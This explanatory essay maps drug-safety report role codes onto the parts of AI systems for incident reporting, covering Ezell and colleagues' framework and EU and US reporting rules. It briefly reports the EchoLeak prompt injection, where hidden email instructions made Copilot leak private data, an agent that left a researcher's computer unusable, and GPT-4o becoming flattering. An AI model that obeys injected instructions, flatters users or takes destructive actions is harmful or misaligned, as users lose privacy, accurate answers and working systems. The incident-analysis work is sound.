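# Suspect, Concomitant and Interacting: Drug-Report Role Codes Applied to the Parts of an AI System

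## Drug reports that list several products, and AI systems built from several parts

Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for harm after they go on sale. Its basic document is the individual case safety report, or case report, a structured record of one patient's suspected reaction to one or more medicines. A case report lists the products the patient was taking and gives each a code for its possible role: suspect, concomitant (present but not suspected), interacting, or not administered.

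AI products pose a similar record-keeping problem. A company that offers a chatbot usually combines a trained model from one supplier with its own instructions, its own code and a few outside services. When the product does something nobody wanted, the cause may be one of these parts or an interaction between two of them. People who report AI incidents do not appear to have an agreed code for recording each part's role, and the drug codes are an obvious starting point for one.

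### What a case report records

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, requires a case report to have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected reaction (or certain other observations, such as an overdose), and at least one suspect or interacting product. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. An age, a sex or initials is enough to make someone identifiable, because the aim is only to establish that a particular person exists. A doctor's remark that twenty patients fell ill is not a case report until someone can tie the illness to one of them.

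A report usually involves two parties. The reporter is the person who first describes the case, such as a doctor, a pharmacist, the patient or a relative. The sender is the company or authority that transmits the report. If a patient phones a drug company about a rash and the company's safety staff fill in the form and send it to the regulator, the patient is the reporter and the company is the sender. The staff have to keep the patient's own description and should not add inferences. Any view the company has of the case goes in separate fields. The patient and her doctor can also both report the same rash, and regulators and companies work to find such duplicates.

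In the United States, doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that receives a report must normally forward it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*. The FDA kept these reports in a database called FAERS until March 2026, when it moved the data to a successor, AEMS. In the EU, companies and national authorities submit reports to the equivalent database, EudraVigilance. Patients and their families write a large share of the reports in these databases. *Analysis of drug-drug interactions in spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports from EudraVigilance* (Dubrall, Weber and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,276 German reports from 2017 to 2021 that named a psychiatric drug as suspect or interacting. Consumers were the sole reporters in 45.5% of them and physicians in 28.1%.

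A case report records a suspicion, sometimes a weak one. Drug regulators distinguish an adverse event, which is any unfavourable occurrence in a patient who has taken a medicine, from an adverse reaction, where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. But when a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the European Medicines Agency takes the report itself to imply a suspected reaction, even if the reporter gives no opinion about the cause. When a company collects reports in an organised way, for instance through a study, the reporter or the company must judge a causal link reasonably possible before the company submits them.

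A database of case reports holds many events that the listed medicines did not cause. The European Medicines Agency cautions that case reports alone are rarely enough to confirm that a medicine caused an effect, since the patient's existing illness or a new one may have caused it. openFDA adds that nobody validates the suspect codes in the American data, and that some drugs appear in many reports because many people take them.

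### Why one report lists many products

Drug reports list several products because ill people take many medicines at once. The 9,276 German reports contained roughly 26,000 drugs, close to three per report. Dubrall and colleagues then used a pharmacy reference database to find reports in which a psychiatric drug and a medicine for a bodily illness were known to be capable of interacting. The 1,271 reports they found listed an average of 7.4 drugs each. This average is high partly because a longer list gives the database more pairs to flag, since three drugs make three pairs and seven make twenty-one. Age also contributes. The patients in the flagged reports had a median age of 64, against 49 in the whole set, and older patients tend to have more illnesses to treat. About half of people with psychiatric disorders also have a bodily illness that needs treatment, such as diabetes or heart disease.

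Reporting practice also encourages reports that list several products. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting side effects can make medicines safer for everyone*, a leaflet for the public, asks people to name the other medicines they are taking. In the current electronic format, E2B(R3), suspect and concomitant products go into the same part of the report. The implementation guide from ICH (2013) provides a block of fields that the sender repeats for each product.

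In the American public data, a report lists products and reactions but doesn't link any particular product to any particular reaction. A report with five products and three reactions therefore has fifteen possible pairings. Marking a product as suspect narrows the possibilities somewhat, but doesn't show which of the three reactions the reporter had in mind.

### When two drugs act together

*Understanding drug interactions*, a guide for health professionals from the British Specialist Pharmacy Service, defines a drug interaction as a change in a drug's effect caused by another drug, a food or a herbal product. The interaction may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. It may also cause a reaction that neither drug causes alone, or that either would cause only to a lesser extent. Most interactions are one of two kinds.

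In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the level of another in the body. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 on drug interaction studies* covers those involving enzymes, which break drugs down, and transporters, which carry them across cell membranes. A second drug can inhibit these proteins or induce the body to make more of them. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine. When a patient on simvastatin starts a course of clarithromycin, the simvastatin builds up even though its dose hasn't changed, and the excess can damage muscle.

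In a pharmacodynamic interaction, both drugs act on the same function of the body. Ritter, Lewis and colleagues, in *Drug interactions*, give the example of alcohol and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Both cause drowsiness, and drinking alcohol worsens the sleepiness from the tablet. This can happen without either substance changing the other's level in the body.

The two kinds look different to a reporter. A drink and a sedative are both known to make people sleepy, so a reporter will readily suspect both. Muscle damage is a familiar side effect of simvastatin but an unlikely one for an antibiotic such as clarithromycin. A doctor who does not know about the enzyme could reasonably suspect simvastatin alone and treat the clarithromycin as background, although the patient would have been fine without the clarithromycin.

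The opposite mistake is to see two drugs with a known interaction on one list and conclude that the interaction did the harm. The number of possible combinations is very large and only a small number matter in practice, as the University of Edinburgh's *Drug interactions*, a teaching page, points out. Even a combination that does matter may have had nothing to do with the case at hand. Certain antidepressants (the SSRIs) can increase the risk of bleeding in people who take anticoagulants, medicines that slow clotting. When Dubrall and colleagues read 42 reports that listed such a pair, they found bleeding in 14. The other 28 patients had taken both drugs and had suffered something else. (The one-third figure describes reports that people chose to send in, so it is no guide to how often patients on both drugs bleed.)

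### The parts of an AI system

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings with some independence. For example, an online furniture shop might use a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and can send email. Three parties influence what this agent does. The developer trains the model, the deployer (here the shop) offers the public a product built on it, and the user (here the customer) interacts with that product. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chatbot.

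Six components make up the shop's agent, a component being a part that someone can identify and change separately.

The *base model* is the trained network as the shop received it. It supplies the general ability to read a complaint and write a reply, along with any errors or private details it absorbed from its training data. The developer controls it. The shop can choose a different model or version but cannot change how the model was trained.

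*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a base model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The shop might fine-tune on a few thousand old support conversations so that replies sound like its own staff. Developers nearly always do their own rounds of fine-tuning before release, and deployers may add another, so control is mixed. The shop's base model is therefore the model the developer considers finished and fine-tuned.

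The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the deployer places ahead of the user's input. The shop's might include the opening hours and an instruction to confirm every refund by email. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the system prompt as provided by the developer, which fits a laboratory with its own chatbot, but a shop that rents a model writes the system prompt itself.

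The *scaffold* is the code around the model. It combines the system prompt, the customer's message and the order data into one input, checks that the model's output is a properly formed request, and passes that request to the email service. The deployer usually controls the scaffold, but often builds it on a framework that someone else wrote. Faults in the scaffold can be hard to spot from outside. For example, if the code drops the start of a long conversation, the model replies without it and the reply merely looks careless.

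*Tools* are outside functions that the agent can call, here the order database and the email service. The deployer decides which tools to connect and how much each one lets the agent do, but another company may run the service itself. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent similar to the shop's. It looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. Tools also bring in text from outsiders, such as an incoming email or a web page, and possibly none of the three parties wrote it.

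*User input* is whatever the customer types or uploads. The user controls it, within the deployer's limits on length or file type. Ordinary input can be vague, such as "please sort this out with the delivery people".

Ezell and colleagues instead use three categories: system factors (training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the available information), and errors in how the agent understood or acted. They accept that the distinction between system and contextual factors can be unclear, and want analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a remedy. A division by component is narrower. It identifies only which separately changeable parts were present and who could have changed them, which makes it closer to a list of medicines.

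### A behavior that needs two parts

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop asks the agent to send her refund confirmation to her sister as well, and types in the sister's address. The agent sends the sister the customer's entire order history. The shop's fine-tuning data came from old conversations in which staff habitually pasted the full history into their emails, which did no harm because those emails went to the customer. A month after the fine-tuning, the shop replaced its email tool, which could write only to the address on the account, with one that accepts any address.

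Either change alone would have been harmless. With the old tool, the fine-tuned model would have sent the history to the one person entitled to see it. With the new tool and no fine-tuning, the sister would have received only the refund confirmation. The case is invented, but the pattern is plausible. OpenAI suspected that several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately combined to make a 2025 version of GPT-4o overly flattering.

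The other four components were also present. The system prompt told the agent to confirm refunds by email, the scaffold passed the request along as designed, and the base model wrote the message. The customer supplied the address, and nothing would have gone to her sister without it, but it would be odd to blame her for the request. Someone at the shop now has to write this up. "The AI leaked customer data" is true, but it suggests the developer was at fault, and the developer may have had little to do with it. "The email tool was misconfigured" is also true, but anyone who acted on it alone would leave in place a model that still pastes in full histories. When a behavior needs two or more components together, what should the report record about each component, including those that were merely present?

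## Recording what was present when the event happened

Nobody can give a role to a component that the report leaves out. If the furniture shop's write-up never mentions the email tool, a later reader can't suspect the tool or rule it out. Someone therefore has to decide what to list before anyone assigns roles, and drug safety staff have detailed rules for that decision.

### One block for each product

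The E2B(R3) format dates from 2013 and is still current; ICH (2026) issued new training material on it in January. The sender fills in a separate drug block for each product, and the same fields are available for a concomitant vitamin tablet as for the main suspect.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013), the EU edition of the ICH guide, requires two fields in every drug block, the drug's role and its name as the reporter stated it. The reporter's wording matters because a manufacturer may sell one product under different names in different countries. The sender then adds a standard code for the exact product if one exists, and otherwise lists each active ingredient.

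Many of the other fields are optional. They cover the dose and how often the patient took it, the dates of the first and last doses, the form (tablet, injection) and the route into the body, the reason for the treatment, and the total dose up to the start of the reaction. A further code marks anything unusual about the product or its use, such as a counterfeit or expired drug, an overdose, or a batch that a laboratory tested and found within specifications.

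The batch number has its own field. Two packs with the same name may come from different production runs, and if one run is contaminated, reports with batch numbers will help identify it. Reports with only the name would make the whole product seem at fault.

The block also has a field for what was done with the treatment because of the reaction: withdrawn, dose reduced, dose increased, dose unchanged, unknown, or not applicable. "Not applicable" is used, for example, when the patient died or had finished the course before the reaction began. ICH explains that "withdrawn", combined with the outcome of the reaction, describes a dechallenge, which means stopping a drug to see whether the reaction fades.

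At the end of the block, the sender can link the drug to each reaction separately, recording the time from the first dose to the reaction, the time from the last dose, and whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. A full E2B(R3) report can therefore include the drug-to-reaction links that the American public data lack.

### Drugs the patient had stopped, and drugs given afterwards

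Whether a product gets a block depends partly on timing and partly on suspicion. In an invented example, a seventy-year-old woman takes simvastatin for cholesterol and ramipril for blood pressure every day. She finishes a week of clarithromycin on a Friday. Her thighs begin to ache on Sunday, and on Monday she starts taking paracetamol for the pain. Two years earlier, she had stopped taking another cholesterol medicine because it upset her stomach.

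Simvastatin and ramipril get blocks because she was taking both when the pain began. Paracetamol is left out because the guide excludes medicines that treat the reaction. The guide gives no reason, but a drug she first took on Monday can't have caused pain that began on Sunday.

The old cholesterol medicine belongs in a separate part of the report called past drug history, which covers relevant drugs that the patient stopped before the event and that nobody suspects. ICH also allows this part to include earlier experience with similar drugs. According to ECA Academy's *Updated ICH E2B(R3) Q&As on ICRs*, earlier doses of a multi-dose vaccine also go there if nobody suspects them.

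Clarithromycin is hard to code because she stopped taking it two days before the pain began. If her doctor suspects it, it gets a block in the drug section. If not, it belongs in past drug history, because a concomitant drug is one that the patient was taking when the reaction was observed. A doctor who doesn't know that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin has little reason to suspect it. The drug that probably did most to cause the harm would then be missing from the drug section, and an analyst who searches only that section for the two drugs together would not find her case.

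It is hard to think of a better rule, although this one looks flawed. A suspect drug has no time limit because some reactions come late. ICH gives the example of a single dose of an antibiotic that someone suspects of causing diarrhoea a week later. Drugs also leave the body at different speeds, and more slowly in patients whose kidneys or liver work badly. The guide therefore calls for medical judgment about whether a drug the patient has stopped could still be responsible. When nobody suspects a drug, there is no such judgment to make, and without some other cut-off every report would have to include every drug the patient had ever taken. The date of the reaction is a crude cut-off, but anyone with the prescription record can check it.

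Some treatments, such as radiotherapy and certain dietary supplements, don't fit a drug block. For these, the sender answers "true" to a question about other concomitant therapies and describes them in the written account of the case.

### What an AI incident report would have to hold

Ezell and colleagues propose the closest thing to a drug block for AI agents. They sort the information an investigator would need into activity logs, system documentation, and information about tools, and they separate what belongs in the incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

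Ezell and colleagues want an activity log, a record of inputs and outputs, for each component. For the furniture shop's agent, the logs would hold the system prompt as the model received it, the customer's message, the order data the database returned, any written reasoning the model produced, and the request the scaffold passed to the email service. An investigator could then see at which step the customer's full order history entered the email. Because such logs contain names and addresses, Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report include only a redacted version, or the harmless parts.

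They want every report to give the exact version of the model and of the system around it, along with settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. The version serves the same purpose as a drug's batch number. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it overly flattering, without changing the model's name. A complaint from that spring that mentioned only "GPT-4o" would not show which version the user had been talking to.

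Change logs serve roughly the same purpose as start dates in a drug report, which help a doctor see what a patient began taking shortly before falling ill. For each new version, the developer or deployer would record the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, and any changes to the scaffold or other components. In the shop's case, the log would show the fine-tuning, then the new email tool a month later, then the leak.

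For each tool, the report would give its name and version, the actions it allows, the data it gives access to, its instructions, and any login it needs. The list of actions may be the most useful item. The shop's old and new email tools could easily both appear as "email service", but they differ in which addresses each could write to. Ezell and colleagues also want the deployer to keep a record, for each use, of what the agent asked the tool to do, what came back, which errors occurred, and the state of the tool before and after.

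Even a complete log can lack relevant facts. If an agent works through a web browser, the log may consist of screen snapshots, which won't show that the user agreed to a website's data collection policy in an earlier session, although that agreement still applies. A drug report could record an earlier event of this kind under past drug history. Ezell and colleagues propose that the developer or deployer report such information on request if they can obtain it, as a company that supplies the browser often can.

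One practical obstacle to a full list is that companies delete logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also have agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. If the sister in the shop's case mentions the odd email six weeks later, part of the record may be gone.

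The other is that no single party can see everything. A patient can usually read the name of a medicine off the box, but the shop's customer can't see the system prompt, and the developer may not know which email tool the shop uses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at how nine safety-critical industries in the United States handle this. In one example, they cite a study estimating that the aviation authority's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% sent in by others. Reports about an AI agent could build up in a similar way, with the customer supplying her message, the shop its system prompt, and the developer the model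 version. This only works if somebody recognises that the three reports describe the same event, which could be difficult without a shared case number.

### Kinds of cause and lists of parts

Ezell and colleagues collect all this information to explain incidents by the three kinds of cause. Their approach comes from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a crash back from the pilot's error through cockpit conditions to supervision and company policy.

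*System factors* are problems in the parts of an agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training or its system prompt. *Contextual factors* are conditions of the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool that is down or allows too much, or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in how the agent carried out the task, which Ezell and colleagues divide into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They give the example of a coding assistant adding card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer every month (understanding), build its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). The term describes the agent's visible behavior and does not imply that it has a human-like mind.

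Cognitive errors happen closest in time to the harm, but in this account they arise from the system and the context. The three kinds of cause therefore form a chain, and one incident will often have all three.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot give away private information without the user doing anything. The system factor was a scaffold that filtered out neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error is uncertain, since Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or may have recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway.

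This explanation is useful, and each factor suggests a remedy, but it doesn't record which version of the model was underneath Copilot, what the system prompt was, or which other tools were connected at the time. Someone who runs a different product on the same model can't tell from it whether to worry.

In the shop's case, an analyst would probably call the fine-tuning data a system factor and the new email tool a contextual factor, and might add a cognitive error because the agent sent more than the customer had asked for. The base model, the system prompt and the scaffold would not appear, so a reader couldn't tell whether the analyst had examined them and found nothing or had never thought about them. A drug report would list ramipril as concomitant, so a reader would know that the patient was taking it and that the reporter didn't suspect it.

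The three kinds of cause also don't correspond to parts that someone can change. Bad training data could have entered with the base model or with the shop's fine-tuning, which different companies control. A tool can contribute through the actions it permits or the text it brings in. A cognitive error doesn't correspond to any component, because a misunderstanding can't be removed and replaced. Broad categories also lose detail. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after a misread stop sign. A classification scheme without enough context might put both under the same type of harm and the same technical cause.

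The categories' contextual factors include a conflict between the system prompt and the user's instructions. A list that merely named the parts would miss this conflict, since both might be unobjectionable alone.

A report could easily contain both. Ezell and colleagues match each item of information to the kinds of cause it can reveal: system prompts to system factors, user prompts and tool details to contextual factors, and the model's outputs and written reasoning to all three kinds of cause. They add that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its output. This is a reason to keep the plain list of parts even when the reasoning seems to explain the event.

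### What the official forms ask for

The EU has the most detailed official list of fields. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the matching form to 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists nine items for the provider to report: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, its recommendations to the authorities, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns it has noticed since release, such as near misses.

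The model is the only component with its own item. The others can appear in the chain of events or in the root cause analysis, which covers the inputs behind the harmful output, any safeguards that failed, and other contributing factors. The table compares this with what Ezell and colleagues propose.

| Component | Ezell and colleagues: in the report | Ezell and colleagues: kept for investigators | EU Code of Practice, as act legal lists it |
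|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, link to public documents | Training details, change log | Own item |
| Fine-tuning | Only through the exact version | Data, feedback and methods for each update | Only as a contributing factor |
| System prompt | Redacted log, where relevant | Full text | As an input, in the root cause analysis |
| Scaffold | Only through the system version | Logs, record of code changes | As a contributing factor or failed safeguard |
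| Tools | Name, version, actions, access, instructions | Calls, results, errors, state | Only as a contributing factor |
| User input | Redacted log, where relevant | Full text | As an input, in the root cause analysis |

The first report is due between two and fifteen days after the provider learns that its model was involved in the incident, depending on the harm. It covers the first seven items, so it names the model, and the root cause analysis can follow later. Providers then update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In drug terms, the first report has a block for one product, the sender's own. Other components may come up in the chain of events, but the form doesn't require the provider to list those that were present and didn't seem to have contributed. When a drug company reports a reaction to its own medicine, it must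 also include a block for every other product the patient was taking, including competitors' products.

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. A drug company can find out what other medicines a patient took by asking her or her doctor. A model provider would have to ask the shop, which may regard its system prompt as a trade secret. The Code allows for this by having providers report to the best of their knowledge and record what is missing. Providers must also keep their documentation for at least five years, far longer than Anthropic kept its logs by default.

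The EU has a second form for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of the whole system must submit this form, and is better placed to know the system's parts. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the form's five sections, including one for data about the system. The administrative section of the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) requires the date on which the "manufacturer" realised that it had to report, a word that seems to come from the EU's form for faulty medical devices. The section also has a field for whether the report is initial, follow-up or final, which act legal would have expected in the form for general-purpose models too.

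The European Commission published a draft of the high-risk form in September 2025, expecting the duty to apply from August 2026. It said it wanted the rules to fit with the OECD's common reporting framework. The EU has since moved duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in the United States, has proposed standard contents for mandatory incident reports. These include the type of incident, the harm, the people affected, technical data, and the circumstances. CSET describes the set as intentionally high level. A form based on it could list every component under technical data or leave most out, depending on who drafts it. CSET also wants an independent agency to look for facts that aren't apparent when the first report comes in.

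California has gone furthest among the states. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Cal OES will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Its page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites reports from the public as well as from developers, so the office could receive reports of the same incident from both.

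The California law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The exclusion is reasonable, since a developer shouldn't be held responsible for a model that merely happened to be running. But a developer who relies on it has to judge the model's part at the start, perhaps before anyone has established what the other software was or did. By contrast, a drug company can't drop a report because its medicine probably played no part if the patient suspects that medicine. New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

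Outside government, the best-known collections are public databases such as the AI Incident Database. They rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues find that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. The AI Incident Database classifies technical causes where public information permits. For example, it attributed the offensive remarks of the Korean chatbot Luda to "distributional bias", which identifies a kind of cause but not the part of the product to change.

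### What companies publish about their own systems

Some of the missing information is public. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests it ran on it, and Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to link to the card instead of copying it. The card can't describe the shop's product, however, because the developer writes it without knowing what system prompt, scaffold and tools the shop will add. The developer also chooses the prompt, scaffold and tools for its own tests, so a reader who wants to compare misbehavior in a test with an incident needs to know those choices as well as the model's name.

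Developers sometimes disclose more about a component once it has attracted attention. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chatbot, Claude, and in September 2024 it added an instruction to stop describing news from after Claude's training as unverified or as rumour. Ezell and colleagues still had to guess why Anthropic added it. xAI blamed an altered system prompt when its chatbot Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations in May 2025. The public notices about EchoLeak describe what an attacker could do but omit the design of Copilot's filters, so an outsider can't judge whether Microsoft's repair is sufficient.

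One of the more complete public accounts comes from a user. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent made changes that left that computer unusable. Shlegeris opens his post about it by describing the agent as a wrapper around Claude that could run commands and read their output, and he quotes his request. Those few lines identify the model (though not its version), the scaffold, the tool and the user input. He could give these details because he was running the agent himself. The furniture shop's customer saw only a chat window, so she could have fully described only her own message.

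## The four role codes in drug reports

In an E2B(R3) case report, each product has a compulsory role field, G.k.1, which takes one digit: 1 for suspect, 2 for concomitant, 3 for interacting and 4 for drug not administered. The field has no value for "unknown", so whoever completes the report has to choose one of these roles for every product.

The reporter usually determines a drug's role. ICH asks the sender to record the role the reporter gave, and to choose one only if the reporter gave none. If a patient tells a drug company "I think the new tablets gave me a rash", the tablets are suspect, even if she has never heard of the code. If she also mentions a daily aspirin and says no more about it, the company's staff have to choose the aspirin's code themselves.

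ICH also requires every report to contain at least one product that is suspect, interacting or not administered, so a report that lists only concomitant products is invalid. If a doctor or patient sent the report in unprompted, at least one product should be suspect, and an interacting product counts as suspect. Code 4, drug not administered, is mainly for clinical trials, where something can go wrong before the patient has taken the trial drug.

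### Suspect and concomitant

ICH defines a suspect product as one that the patient took and that the reporter suspects of having contributed to the reaction. The product doesn't have to be the main cause, and a reporter can suspect any number of products.

The field cannot rank the suspects or show how strongly the reporter suspects each one. *ICH guideline E2B (R3)* (2017), a set of questions and answers that ICH wrote and the European Medicines Agency published, includes the question of whether a company should assume that a case forwarded by a regulator is at least a "possible" reaction. ICH answers that an unprompted report contains a suspicion, but that there is no universally accepted definition of "possible". Code 1 can therefore mean that a specialist is nearly certain or that a patient has a hunch. Methods for grading the suspicion use other fields.

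The condition that the patient took the product has exceptions. In one ICH example, a woman has a miscarriage after her partner began taking a medicine before the pregnancy. She is the patient, but the drug section lists her partner's medicine as the suspect, with an extra code to show that the father took it. Similarly, if a breastfed baby reacts to a medicine the mother took, the baby is the patient and the mother's medicine goes in the drug section.

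A concomitant product is one that the patient was taking when the reaction was observed but that the reporter doesn't suspect of causing it. It may be unrelated to the reaction, but nobody needs to have ruled it out.

To be concomitant, a drug must have been in use when the reaction began, but this can be hard to check afterwards. The notes to the American public data, FDA's *ASC_NTS.DOC File for the Quarterly Data Extract (QDE)* (2016), include a real case from 1997 with four drugs. Aricept, a medicine for Alzheimer's disease, was suspect, and estrogens, Prozac and Synthroid were concomitant. The report gave dates for Aricept, which the patient took from April to 13 June and again from 20 June, but none for the other three. A reader has to trust that the patient was still taking those three when the reaction began.

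Each product gets one role for the whole report, even if the patient had several reactions. Suppose a woman on an antibiotic develops a rash and a headache, and her doctor blames the antibiotic for the rash only. The antibiotic is coded as suspect, and the role field can't show that the doctor blames it for only one of the reactions. The sender can record that only in the fields that link a drug to each reaction.

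### Interacting

If the reporter suspects that two or more drugs interacted, all of them get code 3. In the earlier example of simvastatin and clarithromycin, both drugs would be coded as interacting, although only simvastatin damages muscle. The code therefore suits a drug like clarithromycin, which would probably have done no harm by itself.

Code 3 (interacting) is more specific than code 1 (suspect). Suppose a patient takes two sedating medicines and falls. A doctor who thinks either medicine might have made her unsteady would code both as suspect. A doctor who thinks she fell because she took them together would code both as interacting.

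The rule is different when a drug interacts with something that isn't a drug. Grapefruit juice can slow the breakdown of simvastatin, much as clarithromycin does. If a patient taking simvastatin drinks a lot of the juice and develops muscle aches, the simvastatin is coded 3 (interacting) and the juice gets no role code. A report can therefore contain a single interacting drug, which an analyst who expects interacting drugs to come in pairs could mistake for an error.

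The juice still affects which reactions are listed. ICH has the sender record the type of interaction as an event, using a term such as "drug interaction", "food interaction" or "alcohol interaction" from MedDRA, the standard dictionary of medical terms for these reports. In the grapefruit case, the list of events would contain both muscle pain and a food interaction. The second entry would not identify the food, so the sender would have to name the juice in the written account.

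Listing an interaction next to muscle pain is a little odd, since the interaction is an explanation and the pain is a symptom. Someone who counts reactions in a database will count both. The order of the list doesn't help tell them apart, because the FDA warns that the order of terms in its public files does not imply priority.

Evaluators count interacting drugs as suspect drugs, so a company that wants every report in which somebody suspected clarithromycin must search for codes 1 and 3. Searching for code 1 alone would miss the reports that code clarithromycin as interacting, in which the reporter had the most definite idea of what the drug did.

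The code also doesn't record which drugs interacted with which. If four drugs in a report have code 3, the reporter may have suspected one interaction among all four or two separate pairs. Only the written account can show which.

### Drug not administered

Code 4 is for a product the patient never took, and ICH allows it in two situations.

One is a clinical trial in which the event happens after the patient signs the consent form but before she receives the trial drug. Suppose a woman joins a trial of a new blood pressure medicine. The trial requires a washout, a period when participants stop their usual treatment so that it doesn't affect the results. On the ninth day of the washout, she is taken to hospital with dangerously high blood pressure.

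The trial drug can't have caused the event, because the participant hasn't had any. The organisers may still have to report the event under the trial's rules, and the report needs a drug block. They enter the trial drug with code 4 and complete only its role, its name and the field for what was done with the treatment. They explain the cause in the written account. Here the likely cause is that she stopped her old tablets, so the coded part of the report may list only a drug that can't have caused the event.

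The other situation is a medication error in which the patient received a different drug from the one prescribed. For example, a doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for a woman's itching. The pharmacist misreads the name and dispenses hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and she faints the next morning. The report needs a block for each drug. The sender codes hydralazine as suspect, because she took it and it probably made her faint, and hydroxyzine as not administered. The sender also records the error as an event, along with the fainting.

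None of the other codes would suit hydroxyzine. She wasn't taking it, so it can't be concomitant, and if the sender left it out, the report would seem to describe an ordinary reaction to hydralazine. When the report names both drugs, a regulator can see which two the pharmacist confused, and perhaps notice if other pharmacists confuse them too. But anyone who counts all the reports that mention hydroxyzine, whatever its role, will include this one, even though the woman never took the drug.

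Some errors don't clearly fit either situation. If a pharmacy forgets to supply an epilepsy medicine and the patient has a seizure, the patient hasn't received another drug in its place, but ICH's wording for medication errors describes a substitution.

### Primary and secondary suspects in the American files

The FDA's public files use a slightly different set of four codes: primary suspect (PS), secondary suspect (SS), concomitant (C) and interacting (I). The FDA's notes list no code for a drug that the patient didn't take.

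The notes also don't explain what makes a suspect primary. Neither E2B(R3) nor the older format that American companies have used lets the reporter say in the role field which drug is the most likely cause, so the distinction must come from somewhere else, possibly just the order in which the report lists the drugs. An analyst who wants every drug that somebody suspected should include both primary and secondary suspects, along with the interacting drugs.

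The FDA (2017) counted the codes in its file for July to September 2017, which had 1,220,158 drug entries:

| Role | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primary suspect | 351,392 | 28.80% |
| Secondary suspect | 285,599 | 23.41% |
| Concomitant | 578,243 | 47.39% |
| Interacting | 4,924 | 0.40% |

Nearly half of the entries are drugs that nobody suspected. If each report has exactly one primary suspect, as the name suggests, the file covers about 351,000 reports with an average of 3.5 drugs each, and at most 1.4% of those reports contain an interacting drug. The true share is probably lower, because an interaction between two drugs uses the code twice.

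That is a very small share for a population that takes so many medicines together. Harmful interactions may be fairly rare, or reporters may often fail to recognise them. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Each drug entry has only one role code, so a drug can't be coded as both the primary suspect and interacting. If every report must have a primary suspect, one drug in each interacting pair may not be coded as interacting. The FDA's notes don't cover this. Anyone studying interactions in these files would benefit from checking for the "drug interaction" event as well as the role code.

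### From FAERS to AEMS

The FDA's move from FAERS to AEMS in 2026 was mostly a change of database. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives the launch date as 11 March in *FAERS 2026* (2026). The FDA says it used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, all of which AEMS will replace. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May.

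AEMS publishes reports as they arrive, whereas FAERS published them every quarter. The FDA still posts quarterly files under the new name, and released those for January to March 2026 on 28 April. It mentions no change to the role codes in the launch announcement or on its download page, and the last new fields announced on that page date from 2014. PS, SS, C and I therefore appear to be unchanged.

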